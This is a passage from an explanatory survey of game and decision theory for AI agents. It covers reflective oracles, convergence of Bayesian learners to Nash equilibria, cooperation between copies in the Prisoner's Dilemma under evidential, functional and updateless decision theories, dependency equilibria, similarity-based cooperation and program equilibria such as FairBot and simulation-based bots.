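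The full theorem extends this to players who care about the future. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires each player to choose all of its actions with positive probability. If the payoffs of such a game are changed by small random amounts, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

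If each player in matching pennies best-responds to the other's average past behaviour, an outside observer will see their long-run average play converge to the equilibrium frequencies, even though neither player can predict the other's next move.

### Reflective oracles

The regress and the impossibility results both involve agents whose choices depend on exact predictions of each other. Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a device that leaves some predictions undetermined. A *reflective oracle* O answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where M may toss coins and may itself consult O. For programs that always halt and output 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy two conditions:

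P(M outputs 1) > p implies that O(M, p) = 1,

P(M outputs 1) < p implies that O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when the question is the same.

This freedom at the threshold removes the usual paradoxes. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which is a contradiction. The reverse argument rules out q above 1/2, so q must be 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that consistent answers exist for all queries at once, using a fixed-point theorem as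 Nash did for equilibria.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u(1) and u(0) be its payoffs from the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses a test program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

on average. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle about E with a threshold of 1/2 and takes whichever action the oracle returns.

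In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let winning pay 1 and losing 0. Suppose that Alice shows heads with probability a and Bob with probability b. Alice's expected payoff is b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so her test program outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. Bob wants the pennies to differ, so he expects 1 − a from heads and a from tails, and his test program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The oracle's answers have to fit both players:

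| Suppose b is | Then a must be | Bob's test program outputs 1 with probability | Then b must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0, a contradiction |
| below 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1, a contradiction |
| exactly 1/2 | not yet determined | 1 − a | 1/2, which is possible only if a = 1/2 |

In the last row, any a other than 1/2 would force b to be 0 or 1. Both players therefore show heads half the time, as they do in the only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program contains an instruction to randomise. The programs also avoid the infinite loop, because when Alice's test program runs Bob's program to sample his behaviour, Bob's program makes one call to the oracle and stops.

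Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the correspondence with Nash equilibrium is general. Agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In ordinary game theory, the description of a game must list the players separately from the world they act in, but here each player is a program in the environment, as the study of embedded agents requires.

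### A class that contains its own best responses

These agents know the game and each other's programs, so they have nothing to learn. Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents that do learn. They fixed one oracle and considered the class of all environments that a coin-tossing program can compute with access to it. For each agent, the environment includes the other agents. The class contains all ordinary computable environments, since a program doesn't have to consult the oracle. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one or more of the possible outputs.

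Two results make this class a solution. First, a Bayesian mixture of all the environments in the class also belongs to the class. Second, every environment in the class has an optimal strategy that a program can compute with the oracle, by comparing the values of actions as Alice and Bob did. An agent that acts optimally given a prior over the class can therefore be part of an environment in the class. Other agents can include it among their hypotheses even if they are only as powerful as it is.

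The opponent that always does the opposite of what the learner expects is no longer a counterexample. It has to consult the oracle to find out what the learner expects, and the oracle's answer is random when the learner considers both actions equally likely. In the long run, the only consistent outcome is that the learner predicts even odds and the opponent chooses between the two actions at random with equal probability.

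No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to its answers, although nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. The program lists all possible queries. At stage k, it gives the first k queries provisional answers, which are probabilities that are multiples of 2^−k, and checks them for consistency by running the queried programs for k steps. If it cannot extend its earlier answers consistently, it revises them. There are only finitely many options at each stage, and an infinite chain of consistent ones exists, so every answer eventually converges.

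The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applied immediately to Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, found that this claim was not formulated entirely correctly and had not been proved. The theorem requires beliefs about the opponents' strategies, and the 2016 paper had not constructed a suitable class of strategies. The later paper uses the class of all strategies computable with the oracle and constructs a mixture strategy ζ within it. For each strategy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. A player who expects its opponents to act like ζ therefore has a grain of truth whichever strategies in the class they use, and its own best response also belongs to the class.

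With this construction, Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for any computable repeated game that the players know. For every margin ε, with probability one, play eventually stays within ε of that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues also show that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to a claim in the 2016 paper. They extend the proofs from two actions to any finite number and apply the method to an agent that predicts its own actions.

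Neither impossibility result rules this out, because the new class violates an assumption of each. Nachbar's theorem also requires that, for every randomised strategy in the set, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some minimum probability. One strategy in the class breaks this condition. In round t, it queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

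Foster and Young's theorem concerns payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs, which have probability zero under any such draw because almost all real numbers are not computable, so the two theorems do not conflict. The restriction is reasonable for AI systems, since a machine's payoffs would have to be computable. In their setting, players can also be exactly indifferent between two actions, which Foster and Young considered infinitely unlikely. This is possible because the oracle determines the missing probabilities for programs that do not halt, and so can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value.

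### Agents that do not know the game

Bayesian agents can fail if they have to learn the game as well as each other's strategies. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The agent that wins when the pennies match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third, though either could win every round by adjusting to the other. But each has a prior that makes it almost certain that departing from its habit would earn it zero reward forever. Neither tests this belief, so neither discovers that it is false. Both priors give the truth a positive probability, so a grain of truth is not enough here.

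The solution is to make the agents explore. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It follows each policy long enough to cover all but a small share of the total weight it gives to future rewards, and it reduces this share over time. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step and a share of 10 per cent, it follows the policy for 22 steps. If all agents in a computable game use this method over the oracle's class of environments, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response converges to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contains the proofs of the 2016 paper's multi-agent results.

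For this to work, the agents don't have to know the rules, how many opponents they have, or even that they have any. Wyeth and colleagues do require the weights in an agent's prior to sum to exactly 1. Some standard priors that favour simple programs sum to less than 1, and an agent sampling from one of them might never finish drawing an environment.

### What the solution assumes

There are many reflective oracles, and all the agents must consult the same one. Suppose Alice and Bob change the rules so that both win when the pennies match. Alice's test program still outputs 1 with probability b, and Bob's now outputs 1 with probability a. One reflective oracle makes both show heads, another makes both show tails, and a third makes both choose at random with even odds. If Alice consults the first and Bob the second, each responds correctly to a false prediction of the other's choice, and the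 pennies never match. The shared oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play, in addition to helping them reason.

Learning cannot always correct such a mismatch. Any strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes them all computable, so an agent's hypotheses may not include an opponent that uses a different oracle. (They always include ordinary computable opponents.) Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for partly cooperative systems, such as members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. Limit-computability does not remove the problem either, because two agents that run the same approximation but stop it at different stages may hold different answers.

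The guarantees are also asymptotic, so they do not bound how many rounds the agents need or how much they lose along the way. An exploring agent may take an action that permanently destroys its prospects. The convergence theorem compares its later behaviour only with the best it could still do from that point, so an agent that has lost everything counts as playing optimally. Agents that learn an unknown game also learn only about situations that arise. They may remain wrong about how other agents would respond to a move that nobody makes, including whether those agents would carry out a threat.

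Finally, a Nash equilibrium may be bad for everyone. Dividing the payoffs of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 3 puts them on the required scale from 0 to 1. Cooperating then lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other player does, so if cooperation is action 1, the test program outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. This is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle must answer 0, and both players defect. In the repeated game, Bayesian learners may settle on cooperation or on permanent defection, and the convergence theorem allows both.

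Even two copies of the same program defect in the one-round game. Each compares its actions while holding the other's choice fixed, as causal decision theory recommends, although both run the same calculation and will reach the same answer.

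## Agents whose choices are correlated

When two copies of a deterministic program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, they either both cooperate or both defect. Philosophers and alignment researchers disagree about whether this gives either copy a reason to cooperate, since neither copy's choice affects the other's.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gets 1 point for defecting and 2 points if the other player cooperates. The 1 point is like the thousand dollars in the transparent box, which the agent can always take. The 2 points are like the million, which depends on what somebody else has done. If the two players think alike, each player's choice is a good prediction of the other's.

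Suppose a player believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability p. Evidential decision theory gives these expected payoffs:

cooperating: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p,

defecting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p.

Cooperating is better when p exceeds 3/4. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the two agents choose independently and each is equally likely to cooperate or defect, p is 1/2 and defecting is better by 1 point on average.

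As in Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner assigns the same probability q to the other player's cooperation whichever action it considers. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 2q + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, even when the other player is a copy of the reasoner. Lewis accepted this conclusion.

The causal rule keeps agents from mistaking evidence about an outcome for control over it. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* gives the example of palm reading. A palm might be evidence about a person's fate without controlling it, and people who notice they are reasoning from such evidence can usually do better by considering only what their actions cause. Defenders of cooperation reply that the copies are a different case, because the causal calculation holds the other player's choice fixed when comparing cooperation with defection, and copies can never reach an outcome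 in which only one of them defects. To a causal theorist, this shows only that the copies will act alike, and each would still have gained a point by defecting. The payoffs alone don't determine which comparison is right.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the argument to players who are not copies. He reasoned that if all players in a symmetric game are fully rational and know that the others are too, they should expect to reach the same answer, so each should choose the action that is best if everyone takes it. He called this "superrationality". In 1983 he sent a prisoner's dilemma to 20 acquaintances by letter, and 14 of them defected.

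In one variant of Hofstadter's game, each of the 20 players can either cooperate by giving every other player 2 dollars or defect by taking 5 dollars. Each player gets 38 dollars if all cooperate and 5 dollars if all defect. If a player expects each of the others to match its choice with probability p, cooperating pays 38p on average and defecting pays 5 + 38(1 − p), so cooperating is better once p exceeds about 0.57. The threshold is lower than in the two-player game because the player's choice is evidence about 19 people instead of one. But this reasoning only works if the players' choices are actually correlated, and the replies to Hofstadter's letter suggest that intelligent people don't reliably reason alike.

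Acting alike can also be a disadvantage. At the crossing described earlier, the drivers need one car to go and the other to stop. If two copies each go with probability q, each has an expected payoff of q(1 − q) − 100q², which is never more than about 0.0025, compared with 0.5 when a traffic light signals one to go and the other to stop.

### Choosing the output of a shared procedure

Alignment researchers developed a family of decision theories that also recommend cooperating with a copy, but for a different reason. The main ones are Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory. All three treat a choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places. The agent considers what would happen if the procedure had a given output everywhere it runs, and picks the output with the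 best results. In the copies' dilemma, each copy gets 2 if the procedure outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect". In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent runs the same procedure as the agent, so these theories recommend taking one box.

They differ from evidential decision theory when a correlation has some other source. If a medical condition causes both a symptom and a tempting behaviour, the behaviour is evidence of the condition, so an evidential reasoner seems to have a reason to avoid the behaviour. Functional decision theory gives no such reason, because the condition does not depend on the output of the agent's procedure. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who already feels the temptation learns nothing more about the condition by giving in.

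Updateless decision theory also has an agent choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails gains nothing by paying. But a policy of paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = 4,950 dollars on average, so an updateless agent pays.

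These theories require an agent to work out what would happen if a procedure's output were different. For a deterministic procedure, this means supposing something logically impossible, the same difficulty as in the five-and-ten problem. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this.

Dai himself has come to doubt that updateless decision theory was a clear advance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists several unsolved problems, including one about mixed populations. Imagine a large population of updateless agents and a few causal reasoners, who meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing who is who. If a fraction f are causal reasoners and all the updateless agents cooperate, then the average payoffs are

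updateless agents: 2(1 − f),

causal reasoners: 3(1 − f) + f = 3 − 2f.

The causal reasoners always get 1 more than the updateless agents. When causal reasoners make up a tenth of the population, for example, they get 2.8 and the updateless agents get 1.8. As long as f is below 1/2, the updateless agents still do better by cooperating than by all defecting, which would give everyone 1. But a causal reasoner in this population has no incentive to become updateless.

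One reply is that the causal reasoners benefit from being anonymous, since the updateless agents would defect against any causal reasoner they could recognise. But a few updateless agents among many causal reasoners gain nothing, because the causal reasoners defect against everybody. Cooperation between similar agents is therefore vulnerable when dissimilar agents can pass as similar.

Another problem is that unequal agents may not share a procedure or have any action that counts as "the same" for both. Suppose two players each write down a sum in whole dollars. Each receives its sum if the total is at most 10 dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Two copies would presumably each write 5. But if the stronger player can predict the weaker one by simulating it, the weaker player can write 9, knowing that the stronger one will foresee this and settle for 1. The stronger player would do better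 if it could commit to ignoring what it works out about its opponent. Dai notes that it is unclear how to extend updatelessness to conclusions an agent reaches by pure reasoning.

### Dependency equilibria

Game theory also needs a definition of equilibrium that allows for links of this kind. Correlated equilibrium does not, because a player who considers disobeying its recommendation still expects the others to obey theirs. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposed a different condition. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint distribution over actions in which, for every player i, every action aᵢ that i takes with positive probability, and every alternative b,

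E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) | b].

In a correlated equilibrium, both sides of the inequality are conditional on aᵢ. Here the right-hand side is conditional on b, so a player who considers a different action also revises its expectations about the other players. If an action has probability zero, Spohn defines the conditional expectation as the limit over a sequence of cases in which the action's probability is positive but shrinking.

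The following distribution is a dependency equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Row defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Whatever Row does, Column does the same with probability 3/4, which is the threshold from the copies' dilemma. Row therefore expects 1.5 whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to prefer either. The game has many other dependency equilibria, including mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and none gives either player more than mutual cooperation does. In Aumann's game of chicken, mutual yielding is a dependency equilibrium that gives each player 6, while the most they can both get from a correlated equilibrium is 5.25.

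Some dependency equilibria are much less attractive. In one dependency equilibrium of matching pennies, the pennies always match, so Alice wins every round. Bob has no reason to switch, because he believes Alice's penny would match his whichever side he showed.

Spohn had put the idea aside 24 years earlier because he doubted that it made sense. He concedes that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense", because each player's choice seems to depend on the other's, but he replies that the choices may have a common cause. Something earlier may have shaped both players' beliefs and desires, which in turn produce their actions. A later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, therefore still assumes that the players' choices are causally independent and drops only the assumption of probabilistic independence.

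According to Spohn, players are free to maintain the link between their choices, which justifies cooperation, or to break it and defect. A causal theorist could object that a player who is free to break the link would gain a point by doing so. The definition also assumes that the players have linked beliefs, without explaining how they would acquire them.

### Agents that predict their own actions

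*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows how such beliefs could come from learning. AIXI, devised by coauthor Marcus Hutter, has hypotheses about its environment and updates them only on what it observes. Agents in the new theory have hypotheses about whole *universes*. A universe is a probability distribution over complete histories, so it predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations, and the agent updates its beliefs on both.

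An agent's action can change what it expects others to do. If the agent cooperates, it assigns less probability to universes in which it was likely to defect. If the opponent resembles the agent in most of the universes that remain likely, the agent then expects the opponent to cooperate too. Within each universe, the players still choose independently, so this link exists only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

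The agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff, using probabilities conditional on its actions, as evidential decision theory recommends. Meulemans and colleagues did not use functional decision theory because they found it hard to formalise for sequences of decisions. They also note that current AI models trained to predict text or other data learn to estimate conditional probabilities.

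They measure *functional similarity* by how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment, including the other agents. If a universe consists of policy π and environment ν, and w is the agent's prior, the similarity is

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))].

The average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment. Suppose an agent thinks that it will either always cooperate or always defect, with equal probability, and thinks the same of its opponent. The mutual information is one bit if the agent is certain that they are copies, and zero if it considers the two policies independent. An agent whose prior has zero mutual information behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and Kalai and Lehrer's result about convergence to Nash equilibrium applies. An agent certain that its opponent always does the opposite would also have one bit, because mutual information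 measures dependence rather than similarity.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs shows how cooperation can emerge. The players are two identical agents that care only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment doesn't affect their choices. They don't know they are identical. Each assigns probability α to its opponent being a copy, and 1 − α to its opponent's policy being an independent draw from the same pool of policies.

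Suppose both have defected in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have done so. Copies produce this history with probability m, because one draw determines both players' moves. Independent players produce it with probability m². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the opponent is a copy is now

β = αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

The opponent's probability of cooperating is β higher if the agent cooperates than if the agent defects. Since the opponent's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent, the agent gains 2β points in expectation by cooperating but gives up the 1 point it would get from defecting. It therefore cooperates when β is above 1/2, which requires α to be greater than m/(1 + m).

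As the rounds pass, m falls because fewer policies in the pool fit the history. With α = 0.1, the agents switch to cooperation when m drops below 1/9, and then cooperate forever. But if the policies that never stop defecting against a defector have a combined prior weight of 1/9 or more, m never drops that low and the agents defect forever.

Both outcomes are examples of a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best one, in the evidential sense, given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the actual course of play. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to such an equilibrium in any repeated game whose payoffs the agents know, provided that each agent's prior gives positive probability to every possible history and satisfies a grain-of-truth condition for the true universe, which contains the agent itself. Specifically, for every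 ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents play such an equilibrium with beliefs accurate to within ε. Meulemans and colleagues meet the grain-of-truth condition using reflective oracles or a related device of their own.

An *embedded equilibrium* replaces the agents' private beliefs with a shared account of which universes are possible and how likely each is. An agent consults this account when it considers an action it never takes. If the agents are independent under this account, the Nash equilibria are embedded equilibria. If they are copies of each other, mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is also an embedded equilibrium. Agents that start with the same prior over universes come to behave approximately as in an embedded equilibrium.

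An agent can be wrong about how similar another agent is to it and never find out. Two agents that always cooperate never see what happens if one defects, so nothing tests their belief that the other would defect too. The problem is worse when agents also have to learn their payoffs. There, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, because each agent may believe that any other behaviour would be disastrous. The same is true of the corresponding equilibrium for ordinary Bayesian agents. Such agents can even learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by coming to believe that their environment copies whatever they do, which is false but consistent with everything they observe.

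Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent can reasonably believe other agents are similar to it, because this belief follows from preferring simple hypotheses. A universe with two copies of an agent can be described by specifying the agent's program once, while a universe with two different agents of similar complexity requires two programs and a description about twice as long. A prior that gives more weight to shorter descriptions therefore favours universes with similar agents. They prove that under such a prior, the mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment is always positive.

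Positive mutual information may not be enough for cooperation. In the repeated game, any α above zero makes the mutual information positive, but the agents defect forever if α is too small. A preference for simplicity also gives an agent no information about the particular opponent it faces. In a single encounter, an agent that mistakes a defector for a copy of itself cooperates and gets 0.

### Cooperation based on a similarity score

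Direct evidence of similarity would reduce this risk. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies a game in which two people, the principals, each submit a policy to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. This number reveals much less than the other policy's source code would. The setup also avoids the philosophical dispute about causation, because a principal who submits a different policy changes the number that the other policy receives. A principal who reasons causally can therefore have a reason to submit a cooperative policy.

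In the simplest version, each principal chooses a threshold for its policy. Each policy receives a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. Mutual cooperation gives each side 3, a lone defector gets 4, and the other payoffs remain 1 and 0. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

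If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9, its policy defects 20 per cent of the time, which gains the principal 0.2 points on average. But the gap of 0.1 makes the other policy defect 10 per cent of the time, which loses the principal 0.3 points, so it ends up worse off. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the loss would also be 0.2, and the principal would be indifferent. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if both thresholds are 0 or lower, the policies defect even against exact copies.

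The possible equilibrium outcomes depend on how the score measures difference. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other player can force on it, some measure makes that outcome an equilibrium. Some of these measures are contrived, and a lopsided outcome may require a measure that counts a policy as different from its own copy.

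They also prove that more natural measures lead to fair outcomes in a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for copies and reveal little when it is high. The players then get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that is not worse for both of them than another equilibrium, because a principal who was getting less than the other could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This argument doesn't apply to games where the players have different roles, because a copy of one player's policy may be useless to the other.

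Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They designed a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a function, and its distance from two target functions determines how far it counts as cooperating or defecting. Full mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of −1, and full mutual defection gives each −5. They adjusted two networks in turn, each to improve its own payoff against the other.

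Starting from random networks, training generally led to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257 over 26 runs. A network gains by cooperating only if its opponent already responds to similarity, so training did not push either network toward cooperation. When each network was first trained separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

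Much of the cooperation came from the preparation. The networks cooperated almost fully by the end of it, then quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began adjusting to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that learning to tell copies from random opponents may not prepare a network for a trained opponent that will defect, so it may cooperate with policies that are not similar enough. The experiments supplied the networks with a trustworthy score. Outside the experiments, a mediator might provide one, or agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that it could be enough to know that similar training procedures produced both policies, but they did not test this.

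## Agents that read each other's programs

One program can read another's source code before it acts, which can give it much more information than a similarity score does. A player who knows that the opponent will read its program can influence the opponent's action by choosing which program to submit.

### The program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action in an underlying game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

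The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the game is played only once. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, since the best response to a program that always defects is to defect.

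Defection is dominant only if the opponent's action does not depend on the player's choice. Here the player chooses a program, and the opponent's action depends on that program because the opponent's program reads it. This dependence is causal, so causal and evidential decision theorists agree that the best reply to CliqueBot is CliqueBot.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem. A program equilibrium can achieve any combination of payoffs that the players could produce by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least its reservation value. The folk theorem for repeated games relies on punishment in later rounds, but here the game has only one round, and the programs punish deviations within it.

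CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two will defect against each other.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot, which Bárász and colleagues published in 2014, searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express statements about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers.

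As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, but this is harder to work out, because each copy will cooperate only if it first proves that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

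The reason is Löb's theorem, familiar from the five-and-ten problem. If a system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If C is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes C true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove it.
2. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove C.
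3. Both copies are searching for a proof of C, so both find it and cooperate.

The second step relies on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. The proof uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, which states "if Ψ is provable, then C". Suppose that Ψ is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof of C. By step 1, C is then true. So if Ψ is provable, then C is true, which is what Ψ states. This argument proves Ψ, so Ψ is provable, and C follows. Because Ψ refers to itself, the argument doesn't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

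The same argument can produce defection. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the argument above shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than FairBot.

Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets it 2 when defecting would get it 3. PrudentBot, also from Bárász and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. It therefore defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

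The second test requires a stronger proof system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and FairBot's search would succeed. Proving that the search fails therefore requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. PrudentBot runs the second test in Peano arithmetic with this assumption added.

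### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described cannot be implemented, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. In 2019 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This version applies to DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters. If k is large enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

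The limit on proof length can change what a program does. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot that faces DefectBot. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot cooperates, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Trying every possible string in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. However, a ready-made proof only works for designs that the programmers anticipated.

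The result also holds for programs that randomise. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent's code is too tangled to analyse, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. This is a serious limitation for AI systems because, as Cooper and colleagues warn, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

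### Cooperation by simulation

A program can find out what a neural network does by running it. But two programs that simulate each other may never finish, as happened to Alice and Bob in matching pennies. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability e without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

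Suppose both players submit this program. Each program in the chain of simulations ends it with probability e, so the chain is longer than n programs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The average length is 1/e, or ten programs when e is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

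Against a constant defector, the program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies the defection it sees. The defector's expected payoff is

e × 3 + (1 − e) × 1 = 1 + 2e,

which is no more than the 2 points from mutual cooperation as long as e is at most 1/2. An opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 2e + q(1 − 2e), so partial defection doesn't pay either. The opponent also cannot cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

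In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) found that programs that use proofs and programs that use simulation cooperate with each other. FairBot, which uses proofs, cooperates if it is provable that the simulating program cooperates with it. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. Therefore, if it is provable that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this cooperation is provable.

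The simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability e, so PrudentBot has to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability 1 − e rather than always. With this small change, FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program and a fourth design by Critch and colleagues all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. This is some evidence that separately designed programs can cooperate, but their designers were all aiming for mutual cooperation in the same simple game.

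### Which outcomes simulation can reach

With three or more players, the simulations may never end, even if each program cooperates outright with probability e. If every program simulates two opponents, each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that in this case, with e = 0.1, the process ends with probability at most 1/9.

In their solution, each program first draws a random round number. A program on the first round acts immediately. A program on a later round simulates all the programs, including itself, on every earlier round and responds to the resulting history. Each simulation is on an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the process ends. In effect, the programs simulate a repeated game in which a simulated program has no information about how many rounds will follow its own. The number of simulations can still become very large, but many are duplicates,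 and a program that stores its results has a finite expected running time.

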